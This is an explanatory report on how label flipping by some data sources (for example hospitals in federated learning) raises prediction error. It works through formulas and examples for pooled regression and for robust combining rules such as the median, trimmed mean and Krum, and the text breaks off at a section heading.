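# How Prediction Error Grows as More Data Sources Have Flipped Labels

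## Data sources, flipped labels and ways of combining them

Many prediction models learn from data supplied by more than one party. A group of hospitals may combine patient records, or a company may hire hundreds of annotators to label images. Each training example has inputs (a patient's age and blood pressure, say) and a label, the outcome the model should learn to predict. If some parties supply wrong labels, predictions on new cases get worse. How much worse depends on how many parties are wrong and, to a surprising degree, on the rule that combines their contributions.

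Flipped labels are the simplest such fault to analyse. Anyone training on data that may contain them has to work out how prediction error rises with the share of sources that have flipped labels, check the result by experiment, choose a rule for combining the sources, and then decide whether the assumption behind that rule is safe.

### Twenty hospitals and a reversed scale

Suppose 20 hospitals of equal size want a shared linear model of a health score from 0 (sickest) to 100 (healthiest). Each hospital centres its scores by subtracting its own average. The model is y = x·β + noise, where y is the centred score, x is the patient's inputs and β is the list of coefficients to learn. If a few hospitals reverse the scale, so that 100 is the sickest, each of their scores is replaced by 100 minus that score. Their averages change in the same way, so after centring every label is exactly −y instead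 of y. A hostile hospital could produce the same data on purpose.

The example is invented, but real studies have used similar setups. In *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025) trained models on 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals. For two of their three model types, each hospital sent its model's parameters to a central server, which averaged them in proportion to hospital size. They assumed that the hospitals and the server were honest, and plain averaging does not check whether a hospital has reversed its outcome labels. Earlier in the pandemic, 20 institutes trained a model to predict patients' future oxygen needs, without exchanging data (*Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients*).

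A source is one contributor of training data, such as a hospital. Papers also call a source a client, worker or data owner. A label flip changes a label but leaves the inputs unchanged. It replaces the label with its opposite in regression, where labels are continuous numbers, or with a fixed wrong class in classification, where labels are discrete classes.

Class labels can be flipped in more than one way. In *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023) number the L classes from 0 and change label l to L − l − 1, so among ten digits 0 becomes 9 and 1 becomes 8. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) raises each digit's label by one, except that 9 becomes 0. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) describes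 a narrower attack in which malicious participants relabel one class, for instance by labeling every airplane as a bird, and leave the rest correct.

The corrupted share, ε, is the fraction of sources with flipped labels. If 5 of 20 hospitals have flipped labels, ε = 0.25. This equals the fraction of flipped rows only if all sources are the same size and the corrupted ones flip every label, and the two fractions can differ widely. In *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026), malicious clients relabeled drawings of circles as donuts. When five of the ten clients were malicious, the attack had no effect because those five held only 21.4% of the circles. In another run, three malicious clients held 64.3% of the circles, and the model began to mistake circles for donuts.

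### Pooling the data, or only the models

The most direct approach is pooled regression, which fits one model to the rows from all sources, treating every source the same. Flipped and correct labels partly cancel, so the error grows smoothly as ε rises.

Hospitals are often not allowed to share individual records. Federated learning lets the data stay where they are. In each round, a server sends the current model to all sources, each source computes something from its own data and returns it, and the server combines the results into a new model. Li and colleagues compare the two standard versions. In FedSGD, each source returns a gradient, the list of numbers that gives the direction in which to adjust each coefficient. In FedAvg, each source trains the model for several steps and returns the resulting change. In both versions, the server receives one vector per source and needs a rule for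 combining the 20 vectors into one.

### Five combining rules on five numbers

Take one coefficient and five hospitals. Four report fitted slopes of 1.7, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.3. The fifth would have reported 2.1, but its labels are reversed. Least squares is linear in the labels, so its slope comes out as −2.1. The average of the four honest slopes is 2.05. (All the arithmetic on these five numbers is own calculation.)

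The mean adds the reports and divides by their number:

(1.7 + 2.0 + 2.2 + 2.3 − 2.1) / 5 = 1.22.

FedAvg usually weights this average by the size of each source. One reversed hospital in five has cost about 40% of the slope.

The coordinate-wise median, in the definition of Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, takes the ordinary median of each coefficient separately. Here the sorted list is −2.1, 1.7, 2.0, 2.2, 2.3 and the result is 2.0. Their trimmed mean first removes a fraction β of the values at each end (this β is a trimming fraction and has nothing to do with the coefficients). With β = 20%, one value goes from each end:

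(1.7 + 2.0 + 2.2) / 3 ≈ 1.97.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. For single numbers, it is the same as the median. The distances from the median, 2.0, to the reports are 4.1, 0.3, 0, 0.2 and 0.3, which sum to 4.9, and no other point has a smaller total. With several coefficients, the geometric median can differ from the coordinate-wise median. For the reports (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), while the geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the centre of the triangle the reports form.

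Krum selects one report and discards the rest. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, give each of n reports a score, the sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where f is the number of bad sources to guard against. The lowest score wins. With n = 5 and f = 1 there are two neighbours to count, and the report 2.2 wins:

(2.3 − 2.2)² + (2.0 − 2.2)² = 0.05,

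against 0.10 for 2.3, 0.13 for 2.0, 0.34 for 1.7 and 31.25 for −2.1.

Published versions of Krum differ slightly, and the differences can change which report it selects. The variant in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) drops the f furthest reports instead of f + 1, so each score here includes a third neighbour. The report 2.0 then has the lowest score, 0.22, and is selected over 2.2, which scores 0.30. The original needs 2f + 2 < n, which allows at most eight bad hospitals out of 20. The variant works for any f below n/2, so it allows nine. Practitioners often prefer MultiKrum, which averages the m best-scoring reports. With m = 4 it returns 2.05 in this example, exactly the average of the honest reports. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) points out a drawback of both rules, which is that someone must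 specify in advance the largest number of malicious sources to expect.

All of these except the mean are robust rules, meaning rules that limit the influence of a corrupted minority.

### The breakdown point and the honest majority

Statisticians compare such rules by their breakdown point, which for a finite sample is the smallest fraction of the data that someone must replace to push the result arbitrarily far away. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) traces the idea to Frank Hampel's work of 1968 and the finite-sample version to David Donoho and Peter Huber in the early 1980s. The mean of n values has a breakdown point of 1/n, since one absurd value is enough. For the median, *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) gives ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down, which is three numbers out of five or ten hospitals out of 20. The geometric median also reaches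 one half. The trimmed mean above breaks at two out of five, because it removes only one value from each end.

If adding a constant to every input of a rule adds the same constant to its output, corrupting half of the inputs can make the rule's error arbitrarily large. Suppose three inputs are near 1.5 and the other three are copies of them shifted up by some amount λ. Either trio might be the genuine one, and because the rule's output shifts with its inputs, it has no basis for preferring the lower trio to the upper. As λ grows, its answer must end up far from at least one of them.

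If the trainer knows the possible range of the answer in advance, a rule that never leaves that range has a formal breakdown point of 1. Yin and colleagues note that a procedure that always outputs zero is immune to every attack but useless, so a high breakdown point alone does not make a rule useful. In practice, the breakdown point is better read as the corrupted share at which a rule's worst-case error no longer has a useful bound.

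The matching assumption is an honest majority, meaning that more than half of the sources are uncorrupted. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) measures a rule's error as the squared distance between its output and the average of the honest reports, divided by the spread of those honest reports. The worst case is the largest value that any arrangement of reports can produce. With f of n sources corrupted, it is finite only if n − 2f > 0, and for every rule it is at least f/(n − 2f). For 20 hospitals, this minimum is 0.125 with two corrupted, 0.5 with five and 4.5 with nine (own calculation). With ten corrupted, there is no finite value. Because the measure divides by the spread, a rule's output may stray further from the honest average when the honest hospitals' data differ more from one another, which the literature calls heterogeneity.

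Federated systems often draw a random subset of sources each round, so corrupted sources can be the majority in a round even when they are a minority overall. Li and colleagues used all clients in every round for this reason. If eight of 20 hospitals are corrupted and the server draws five at random, the chance that at least three of the five are corrupted is (3,696 + 840 + 56) / 15,504, or about 30% (own calculation).

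### Wrong labels are weaker than arbitrary messages

Most robust rules come from research on Byzantine sources, which can send anything and so are much stronger opponents than a hospital with a reversed scale. In the model of Yin and colleagues, these sources may also know the whole system, including the learning algorithm, and collude with each other. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single Byzantine source can make any fixed weighted average with non-zero weights take any value. In the five-number example, a fifth hospital that knows the other four reports can make the mean −100 by sending 5 × (−100) − 8.2 = −508.2. The median stays between 2.0 and 2.2 whatever the fifth hospital sends.

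A source with flipped labels matches what *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls a poisoned worker, which has wrong labels but follows the training protocol exactly. The paper's example is a secure email system whose users can mark spam as "non-spam" but cannot alter the software that computes the updates. The US standards agency NIST (2025) similarly distinguishes data poisoning, in which an adversary inserts or modifies training samples, from model poisoning, in which the adversary controls the model and its parameters.

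Linear regression shows how much this limits the damage (own calculation). Let b be the current shared model, c the model that a hospital would fit from its correct labels, and Σ the average of xxᵀ over its patients. With half the mean squared error as the loss, the three possible gradients are:

- correct labels: Σ(b − c)
- flipped labels: Σ(b + c)
- a correct gradient sent with its sign reversed: −Σ(b − c)

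Training steps go against the gradient, so correct labels pull the model towards c and flipped labels pull it towards −c, a fixed, finite point. The difference between those two gradients is 2Σc throughout training. A source that instead sends a reversed gradient pushes the model away from c, and pushes harder the further away the model gets. Such a source is Byzantine, although the name for this, "sign flipping", sounds much like "label flipping" and experiments often test the two side by side.

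The mean's breakdown point of 1/n thus applies to Byzantine sources, and does not imply that one hospital with flipped labels ruins an average over 20 hospitals. Peng and colleagues build their analysis on this difference between Byzantine sources and sources with flipped labels. They assume a limit on how far a poisoned gradient can lie from the true one, and prove that the limit exists for softmax regression, a standard linear classifier. A median protects well while most sources are honest, but its error jumps when the share of sources with flipped labels nears one half.

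### The same damage on different scales

Squared error on clean test data is the sum of the noise variance σ² and the excess error. The noise variance is the part of the label's variance that even the true model cannot predict. The excess error is the average of (x·b − x·β)² for a fitted model b, and it can be compared with the signal variance S, the variance of x·β. A model that predicts the average for everyone has an excess error of S, and a perfectly reversed model (b = −β) has an excess error of 4S.

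R² rescales squared error by the variance of the labels: R² = 1 − (excess error + σ²)/(S + σ²). Accuracy measures only how often predictions fall on the correct side of a cutoff, for example whether they correctly place a patient above or below average. Let S = 60 and σ² = 40, and let predictions and labels be jointly normal. The true model's accuracy is then 1/2 + arcsin(√0.6)/π, about 78%, and the other entries follow from the definitions (own calculation).

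| Fitted coefficients | Excess error | Squared error | R² | Accuracy, above or below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0 | 40 | 0.60 | 78% |
| All halved | 15 | 55 | 0.45 | 78% |
| All zero | 60 | 100 | 0 | 50% (coin toss) |
| All reversed | 240 | 280 | −1.80 | 22% |

Halving every coefficient lowers R² by a quarter but leaves accuracy unchanged, because no prediction changes sign. A team that tracked only accuracy would report that the flipped labels had done no harm, even though a doctor who needed the actual score would get a worse prediction.

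Shah and Ghosh (2026), in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, found a related difference between two measures of harm in models that generate images of a requested class. The damage to the meaning of the images grows in proportion to the strength of the poisoning, while the deviation from the correct distribution of images grows with the square of that strength, so weak attacks are less visible on the second measure.

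Overall accuracy is a poor measure of an attack on one class because it averages over all the classes. The attack success rate is the percentage of test examples of the targeted class that the model assigns to the wrong class the attacker wanted. In Perifanis and Pavlidis's run with three malicious clients, overall accuracy fell from 97.62% to 96.48%, a drop that is easy to put down to chance, while the share of circles classified as donuts rose from 0.6% to 12.6%. The model made the same mistake on three of 500 circles without any attack, which gives the 0.6%, and any attack success rate should be compared with a background rate like this. When all ten clients relabelled every circle, the model classified 97.8% of circles as donuts, but overall accuracy was still 87.92% because circles made up only a tenth of the test images. Class recall, the percentage of a class that the model labels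 correctly, would also show the damage, but it does not separate circles mistaken for donuts from circles mistaken for anything else.

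## Working out the error when all data are simply pooled

The error of pooled regression has a short formula when the sources are the same size and have similar inputs. The derivations, tables and worked examples below are this report's own, except where a source is named.

### Deriving the shrinkage factor

Suppose a share ε of the hospitals reverse their centred labels, and the inputs, also centred, have the same covariance matrix Σ in every hospital. Least squares chooses the coefficients b that solve

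(average of xxᵀ) b = average of xy.

With many rows, the average on the left settles at Σ. On the right, an honest row has y = x·β + noise, and the noise is unrelated to x, so xy averages Σβ over honest rows. Over flipped rows it averages −Σβ. Pooling mixes the two in proportion:

average of xy → (1 − ε)Σβ − εΣβ = (1 − 2ε)Σβ.

Cancelling Σ leaves b = (1 − 2ε)β. Every coefficient shrinks by the same factor. The prediction x·b then misses the true value x·β by 2ε(x·β), and the average square of that miss is

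excess error = 4ε²S.

Plain averaging of the hospitals' fitted coefficients has the same limit, since (1 − ε)β + ε(−β) = (1 − 2ε)β. The formula therefore also covers the simplest federated training. If the hospitals differ in size, ε here means the share of rows with flipped labels.

The definition of test R² gives R² = S(1 − 4ε²)/(S + σ²), which reaches zero at ε = 0.5 for any S and σ². The table is for S = σ² = 1 and unlimited data. Its last column is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the sign of the prediction.

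| Corrupted share ε | Fitted coefficients | Excess error | Test R² | Accuracy of the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | β | 0 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.8β | 0.04 | 0.48 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 0.5β | 0.25 | 0.375 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.2β | 0.64 | 0.18 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.75 | −0.5β | 2.25 | −0.625 | 25% |
| 1 | −β | 4 | −1.50 | 25% |

Because the error grows with the square of ε, the first few corrupted sources add little. If k of 20 hospitals have reversed labels, the excess error is k²/100 times the signal variance S. The first reversed hospital adds 1% of S, while the tenth adds 19%. With ten reversed, the model predicts the average for everyone, and with more than ten it does worse than that.

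Centring the labels matters because reversing uncentred labels can also shift their average. Suppose the average health score is 70 and the labels are not centred. A reversed hospital then reports an average of 30, and with five of the 20 hospitals reversed, the pooled model's average prediction is 60. That adds a squared error of 10² = 100 for every patient, which equals the total variance of the labels in the earlier example, where S = 60 and σ² = 40.

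### The direction survives and the scale does not

When fewer than half of the data sources have flipped labels, pooling only shrinks the model's predictions toward zero, so the model still ranks patients correctly and a classifier that uses only the sign of the prediction loses no accuracy. *Noise Tolerance under Risk Minimization* (2011) proves a corresponding result, that linear classifiers fitted by least squares tolerate label noise if every example has the same chance, below one half, of a wrong label. The result also holds for Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for separating two groups.

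Dividing the coefficients by (1 − 2ε) would undo the shrinkage. Scott and Zhang (2019), in *Learning from Multiple Corrupted Sources, with Application to Learning from Label Proportions*, use a more general form of this correction for classifiers. They replace the usual loss with one whose average over noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on clean labels. The correction divides by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, where ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the chances that a positive and a negative label are wrong. With squared loss, labels of ±1 and equal chances ρ, minimising the corrected loss gives the ordinary coefficients divided by 1 − 2ρ.

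The repair requires an accurate estimate of ε, especially when ε is near one half. If the true share is 0.4 but the trainer believes it is 0.45, the trainer divides 0.2β by 0.1 and gets 2β. The excess error is then S, which is worse than the 0.64S of the unrepaired fit. The same overestimate does little harm when the true share is 0.1. The trainer divides 0.8β by 0.7 and gets about 1.14β, with an excess error of about 0.02S, compared with 0.04S for the unrepaired fit.

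The trainer also cannot determine ε from the pooled fit. With S = σ² = 1 and labels reversed at a quarter of the hospitals, the fitted predictions have variance 0.25 and the labels have variance 2. Clean data with S = 0.25 and σ² = 1.75 would give the same two variances, so the trainer cannot tell whether the medical relationship is actually weak or only appears weak because some labels are reversed.

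Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, estimate the noise rate in classification under the strong assumption that one rule in a finite list of candidates fits the clean labels perfectly. That rule disagrees with the noisy labels exactly as often as the labels are wrong, and no other rule disagrees less on average, so the lowest disagreement rate estimates the noise rate. Their procedure tries an upper limit on the noise rate of 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, and so on, drawing more examples each time, until some rule's disagreement rate is safely below the limit. This requires assuming from the start that fewer than half of the labels are wrong. In the regression example, the equivalent of a perfect rule would be σ² = 0, which no hospital can safely assume.

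### How wide the turn at one half is in real samples

With unlimited data, the sign classifier's accuracy drops from 75% to 25% at a single value of ε. With a finite sample, it falls gradually over a range of ε, because chance errors in the coefficients eventually become larger than the remaining signal.

The variance that the pooled fit fails to explain is the total, S + σ², minus the explained part, (1 − 2ε)²S, which comes to σ² + 4ε(1 − ε)S. In least squares with d inputs and N rows, sampling adds roughly d/N times the unexplained variance to the prediction error, so

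excess error ≈ 4ε²S + (d/N)(σ² + 4ε(1 − ε)S).

Flipped labels thus do harm twice, by shrinking the coefficients and by acting as extra noise.

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) confirms both terms. It derives the test error of a linear model fitted to a mixture of real and synthetic data whose true coefficients differ. With flipped labels, the second set of coefficients is −β, so the gap between the two sets is 2β and contributes 4S to the squared prediction error. Substituting 4S into the paper's formula, with no regularisation, gives the expression above with N − d in place of N. The derivation assumes that the gap is independent of β, which is false for flipped labels, but the error of plain least squares does not depend on β once the gap is fixed.

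Their main conclusion also carries over. More data removes the second term but not the first, so with a fixed share of bad data, the error cannot fall below a certain level. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) proves that such a limit also remains when a model learns from one row at a time by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for large models. Training on the synthetic data first and finishing on real data avoids this limit, but the trainer must know which rows are real.

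"Collapse" is a strong word for the effect of a small share of flipped labels. Dohmatob and colleagues warn that even 1% of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from helping. If 1% of labels are reversed, the error floor is 0.0004S. With 20 inputs and S = σ², ordinary sampling error is larger than this floor until the data exceed 50,000 rows.

Near one half the picture is different. The surviving signal has variance (1 − 2ε)²S, and the sampling error is close to d(σ² + S)/N. The two are equal when

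|1 − 2ε| = √(d(σ² + S)/(NS)).

Inside this window, the fitted vector points mostly in a random direction. For d = 20, N = 10,000 and S = σ², the right-hand side is √0.004 ≈ 0.063, so the window runs from about ε = 0.47 to 0.53. At the lower edge, the correlation between the fitted and true predictions is about 0.71, and the sign classifier is right 67% of the time.

If those 10,000 rows come from 20 hospitals with 500 patients each, the window includes only an exact tie, with ten hospitals reversed. The sign classifier's expected accuracy is about 74% with eight hospitals reversed, 70% with nine and 30% with eleven. With ten it averages 50%, and a single fit is typically within about five points of that. The window's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rows, so it covers 0.36 to 0.64 with 500 rows in total and 0.497 to 0.503 with a million.

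The repair is also limited inside the window, because dividing by (1 − 2ε) multiplies the sampling error by 1/(1 − 2ε)². In the same example, the repair cuts the excess error from 0.64 to about 0.10 with eight hospitals reversed, and from 0.81 to about 0.40 with nine. At ε = 0.48, which is inside the window, the repair would raise the error from 0.92 to about 2.5, even if the trainer knew ε exactly.

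### Why the data needed grow as 1/(1 − 2ε)²

Solving the window formula for N gives the number of rows needed to keep the direction: N = d(σ² + S)/(S(1 − 2ε)²). With 20 inputs and S = σ², N is 1,000 at ε = 0.4, 4,000 at ε = 0.45 and 100,000 at ε = 0.49.

Angluin and Laird found the same dependence in classification, where its cause is easier to see. Let ρ be the chance that any one label is wrong, independently of the others, and let r be the true error rate of some rule. The rule disagrees with a noisy label in two cases: the rule is wrong and the label right, or the rule is right and the label wrong. Together these have probability

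r(1 − ρ) + (1 − r)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)r.

Ranking rules by disagreement therefore gives the same order as ranking them by true error for any ρ below one half, but the gaps in disagreement shrink as ρ grows. Compare a perfect rule with one that is wrong 10% of the time. Their disagreement rates are 0% and 10% on clean labels, but 40% and 42% when 40% of labels are wrong. Detecting this five times smaller gap takes 25 times as many examples, because the chance error of a measured rate falls only with the square root of the sample size.

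Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a sample size that is always enough for this method, where H is the number of candidate rules, t the tolerated error rate and δ the accepted chance of failure:

m = 2 ln(2H/δ) / (t²(1 − 2ρ)²).

For 1,000 rules, t = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 3,300 examples when 10% of labels are wrong, 8,500 at 25%, 53,000 at 40% and 212,000 at 45%. These are upper limits, and Philip Laird later found a smaller one that grows with 1/t instead of 1/t². The factor 1/(1 − 2ρ)² is harder to avoid, because *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower limit containing the same factor, even for learners that receive their examples as quantum states.

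Scott and Zhang show that when positive and negative labels are equally likely to be wrong, the best weight for a source in their error bound is proportional to its number of rows times (1 − 2ρ)². A source with 100 rows and 1% wrong labels is worth 96 clean rows, while one with 100 rows and 49% wrong labels is worth 0.04 of a row. In their example of nine sources like the first and one like the second, weighting all ten equally makes the square of the error bound more than 100 times larger than using the best weights.

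The analysis excludes sources whose labels are mostly wrong, but the arithmetic also applies to them. At ρ = 1, the factor (1 − 2ρ)² is 1, as it is at ρ = 0. A hospital that reverses every label is as informative as one that reverses none if the trainer knows about the reversal, because the trainer can flip the labels back.

### Flipped labels as coin tosses

Shrinkage suggests that flipped labels behave like missing information, and Lee and Barber (2022) show in *Binary classification with corrupted labels* that this connection is exact. Flipping each ±1 label with probability ρ gives the same distribution as picking each label with probability 2ρ and replacing it with a fair coin toss. Half of the tosses restore the correct label, which leaves a share ρ wrong. Flipping 25% of labels at random is therefore equivalent to replacing half of them with coin tosses.

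The identity splits the average training loss into two parts:

noisy loss = (1 − 2ρ) × (clean loss + λ × loss on purely random labels), with λ = 2ρ/(1 − 2ρ).

A model does best on purely random labels by keeping its predictions close to zero, so the second part penalizes confident predictions. The weight λ is 0.25 at ρ = 0.1, 1 at 0.25, 4 at 0.4 and 9 at 0.45, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches one half. With squared loss, the penalty divides the best predictions by 1 + λ = 1/(1 − 2ρ), so this derivation also gives the factor (1 − 2ρ).

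Statisticians often add such penalties deliberately, and Lee and Barber show that a few flipped labels can improve a classifier. Their clearest case is logistic regression on classes that a straight boundary separates perfectly. The loss on clean labels has no minimum, because larger coefficients always lower it, and a few wrong labels stop the coefficients from growing forever. The useful share of flipped labels is small and scales with √(d log N / N) in their bound. Flipped labels don't help plain least squares, because both the shrinkage and the extra noise in the excess error formula above raise the error as soon as ε is greater than zero.

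The identity also lets us compare reversed labels with meaningless ones. Suppose a share q of the hospitals send labels with the usual variance but no relation to their patients. These rows contribute zero to the average of xy, so the pooled coefficients tend to (1 − q)β and the excess error tends to q²S. For the same share of hospitals, reversed labels reduce the coefficients by twice as much and cause four times the excess error.

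| Share of hospitals affected | Excess error, random labels | Excess error, reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01S | 0.04S |
| 0.25 | 0.06S | 0.25S |
| 0.5 | 0.25S | S |
| 0.75 | 0.56S | 2.25S |
| 1 | S | 4S |

Random labels never reverse a model's direction. With 20 hospitals of 500 patients each and 20 inputs, the model keeps the correct direction even if 18 hospitals send random labels, since 1 − q = 0.1 is still above 0.063, the value at which the direction is lost. With reversed labels, the direction is lost when ten hospitals send them.

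At a flip rate of exactly one half, it also matters whether labels are flipped row by row or hospital by hospital. If each ±1 label is flipped independently with probability one half, Angluin and Laird note, the errors destroy all information about the true rule. If ten of the twenty hospitals reverse all their labels, the pooled coefficients also vanish, but each hospital's own data remain consistent. Fitting each hospital separately would give coefficients near β for ten hospitals and near −β for the other ten. Pooling discards the record of which rows came from which hospital. With that record, the trainer could separate the two groups but could not tell which one had the correct labels.

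### When the corrupted sources have different inputs

The single factor (1 − 2ε) depends on all hospitals having the same input covariance. Let honest hospitals have covariance Σ₁ and corrupted ones Σ₂. The same derivation gives

b = [(1 − ε)Σ₁ + εΣ₂]⁻¹ [(1 − ε)Σ₁ − εΣ₂] β.

If the inputs are uncorrelated, each coefficient has its own shrinkage factor. For an input with variance v₁ in honest hospitals and v₂ in corrupted ones, the factor is

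((1 − ε)v₁ − εv₂) / ((1 − ε)v₁ + εv₂).

It reaches zero at ε = v₁/(v₁ + v₂), which is one half only if the variances are equal.

Suppose five of the 20 hospitals have reversed labels and the variance of age among their patients is four times that elsewhere, while blood pressure varies equally everywhere. The coefficient of blood pressure halves, as before. The coefficient of age is multiplied by (0.75 − 1)/(0.75 + 1) ≈ −0.14, so it has the wrong sign even though only a quarter of the hospitals are corrupted. If both inputs matter equally in honest hospitals, the excess error there is about 0.78S instead of 0.25S. Dividing both coefficients by the same number cannot correct the fit, because their ratio is also wrong. Corrupted hospitals with unusually uniform patients increase the error less than the simple formula predicts.

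Dohmatob and colleagues define a separate covariance for each source but mostly assume the two are equal, so their simple expression for the error floor depends on the same condition.

Angluin and Laird give a two-point example of the same problem in classification. The correct rule labels both points positive. One point makes up 10% of the examples and has 60% of its labels wrong, and the other makes up 90% and has 48% wrong. Overall, fewer than half the labels are wrong, but the correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of them, while a rule that calls the rarer point negative disagrees with only 47.2%. A learner that minimises disagreement picks the wrong rule, however much data it has.

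An attacker can exploit this. Diochnos separates noise, where chance decides which examples are open to tampering, from poisoning, where an attacker chooses them, up to a fixed limit. In a regression with one normally distributed input, an attacker who flips the labels of only the rows with the most extreme inputs needs about 12.4% of the rows to bring the slope to zero, because those rows carry half of the sum of x². Random flips would take 50%. Reversing all of one hospital's labels has the same effect as random flips only if its patients resemble those at the other hospitals.

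### Linear bounds and measured accuracy

*Quantifying the Impact of Label Noise on Federated Learning* (Ke, Huang and Liu, 2022) proves that the "generalization error" of a federated classifier is at most proportional to the amount of label noise. This does not contradict the 4ε² rule, because the two results measure different things. In the paper, "generalization error" means the gap between one model's loss on clean data and its loss on noisy data, which can be small even when the model is poor.

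With pooled regression, the squared error is σ² + 4ε²S on clean data and σ² + 4ε(1 − ε)S on data with the same share of flips as the training set. The gap between them, 4ε|1 − 2ε|S, rises to 0.5S at ε = 0.25 and falls back to zero at ε = 0.5, where the model has learned nothing and does equally badly on both. A straight line lies above this curve, as Ke and colleagues' result would suggest, but it reveals little about how the excess error grows. They acknowledge that their bound can be loose.

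Their measurements are more informative than the bound. They trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, split between two sources, and changed up to 90% of each source's labels to other digits at random. A straight line fitted the fall in test accuracy with an R² of 0.98. The theory for unlimited data predicts no fall over most of that range, since the correct digit remains the most common label until 90% are wrong. Memorisation is the likely cause of the difference. A model that copied the label of the most similar training image would be right about as often as the labels are, which gives a straight line. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs, test accuracy began to fall after 20 rounds of training, and the overfitting was worse with more wrong labels.

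Newer results also show accuracy falling when far fewer than half the labels are flipped. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), logistic regression on MNIST lost 2.4 percentage points of accuracy with 5% of labels flipped, 4.2 points with 10% and 7.1 points with 20%. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost at most 0.75 points. So "barely suffers until one half" describes linear models with plenty of data for each input, a condition that is harder to meet with images because even an MNIST digit has 784 pixels. With 784 inputs, 10,000 rows and S = σ², the window around one half would stretch from 0.30 to 0.70, and a sign classifier would already lose about three points at 20% flipped.

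When the inputs outnumber the rows, plain least squares can fit every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. Akhtiamov, Ghane and Hassibi (2023), in *Regularized Linear Regression for Binary Classification*, analyse this case for two normally distributed classes with a share c of labels flipped. The labels act like a consistent signal of size 1 − 2c plus a random part of size 2√(c(1 − c)). With 10% flipped, these are 0.8 and 0.6, so the random part is already large. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients, and this penalty is much larger for fitting the random part than for fitting the signal. They conclude that a strong enough penalty can cancel the effect of any share of flipped labels below one half.

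## Working out the error of medians and trimmed means

Pooled regression loses accuracy gradually because each reversed hospital pulls the average further from the correct value. A median depends only on how the reports rank, so reversed hospitals barely affect it until they nearly outnumber the rest. Trimmed means and least absolute deviations fall between these two patterns. Formulas and numbers without a named source are this report's own calculations.

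### Where the median lands

This calculation uses a model with a single positive coefficient β, which each hospital estimates from its own patients and reports. Honest reports are normally distributed around β with standard deviation s, and reports from reversed hospitals are normally distributed around −β with the same s. The spread comes partly from real differences between hospitals and partly from having few patients. If it comes only from having few patients, s² = β²σ²/(nS) for n patients per hospital. With S = σ² and n = 100, s is a tenth of β.

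When s is small compared with β, practically every reversed report lies below every honest one. Half of all reports lie below the median m. If ε is less than one half, that lower half consists of all the reversed reports and some of the honest ones, so

ε + (1 − ε)Φ((m − β)/s) = ½,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Solving for m gives

m = β + s·Φ⁻¹((½ − ε)/(1 − ε)).

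The reversed hospitals rank lowest, so the median moves to a lower honest report. With no corruption, the median is at the 50th percentile of the honest reports. It falls to the 37.5th percentile at ε = 0.2 and the 16.7th at ε = 0.4. When ε exceeds one half, the median is among the reversed reports, and the formula applies in mirror image around −β.

The table assumes β = 1, s = 0.1 and a very large number of hospitals. It shows squared errors in the coefficient, and the last column gives the squared error of plain averaging, 4ε².

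| Corrupted share ε | Median | Squared error, median | Squared error, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.0002 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.003 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.009 | 0.64 |
| 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.018 | 0.81 |
| 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.043 | 0.96 |
| 0.51 | −0.79 | 3.2 | 1.04 |
| 0.6 | −0.90 | 3.6 | 1.44 |

For small ε, the median's squared error is about 1.6s²ε². Like the mean's, it grows with the square of ε, but it depends on the spread of the honest reports, s, instead of the size of the coefficient. When s = 0.1, it is about 250 times smaller than the mean's squared error.

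As ε approaches one half, the median's error grows faster, though still slowly. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) proves that the median's squared error is at most proportional to s²·log(1/(1 − 2ε)), up to a constant inside the logarithm, and proves a lower bound of the same order for every rule. Even at ε = 0.4999, which requires at least 10,000 hospitals, the squared error in the example is only 0.125.

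With 20 hospitals, the median is the average of the 10th and 11th lowest reports. If nine hospitals are reversed, the 10th and 11th are the two lowest of the 11 honest reports, and their average is typically 0.87. With ten reversed, they are the highest reversed report and the lowest honest one, which average about zero. With eleven reversed, the median is typically −0.87. The squared error is therefore about 0.02 with nine hospitals reversed, 1 with ten, and 3.5 with eleven.

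### What can make the median better or worse

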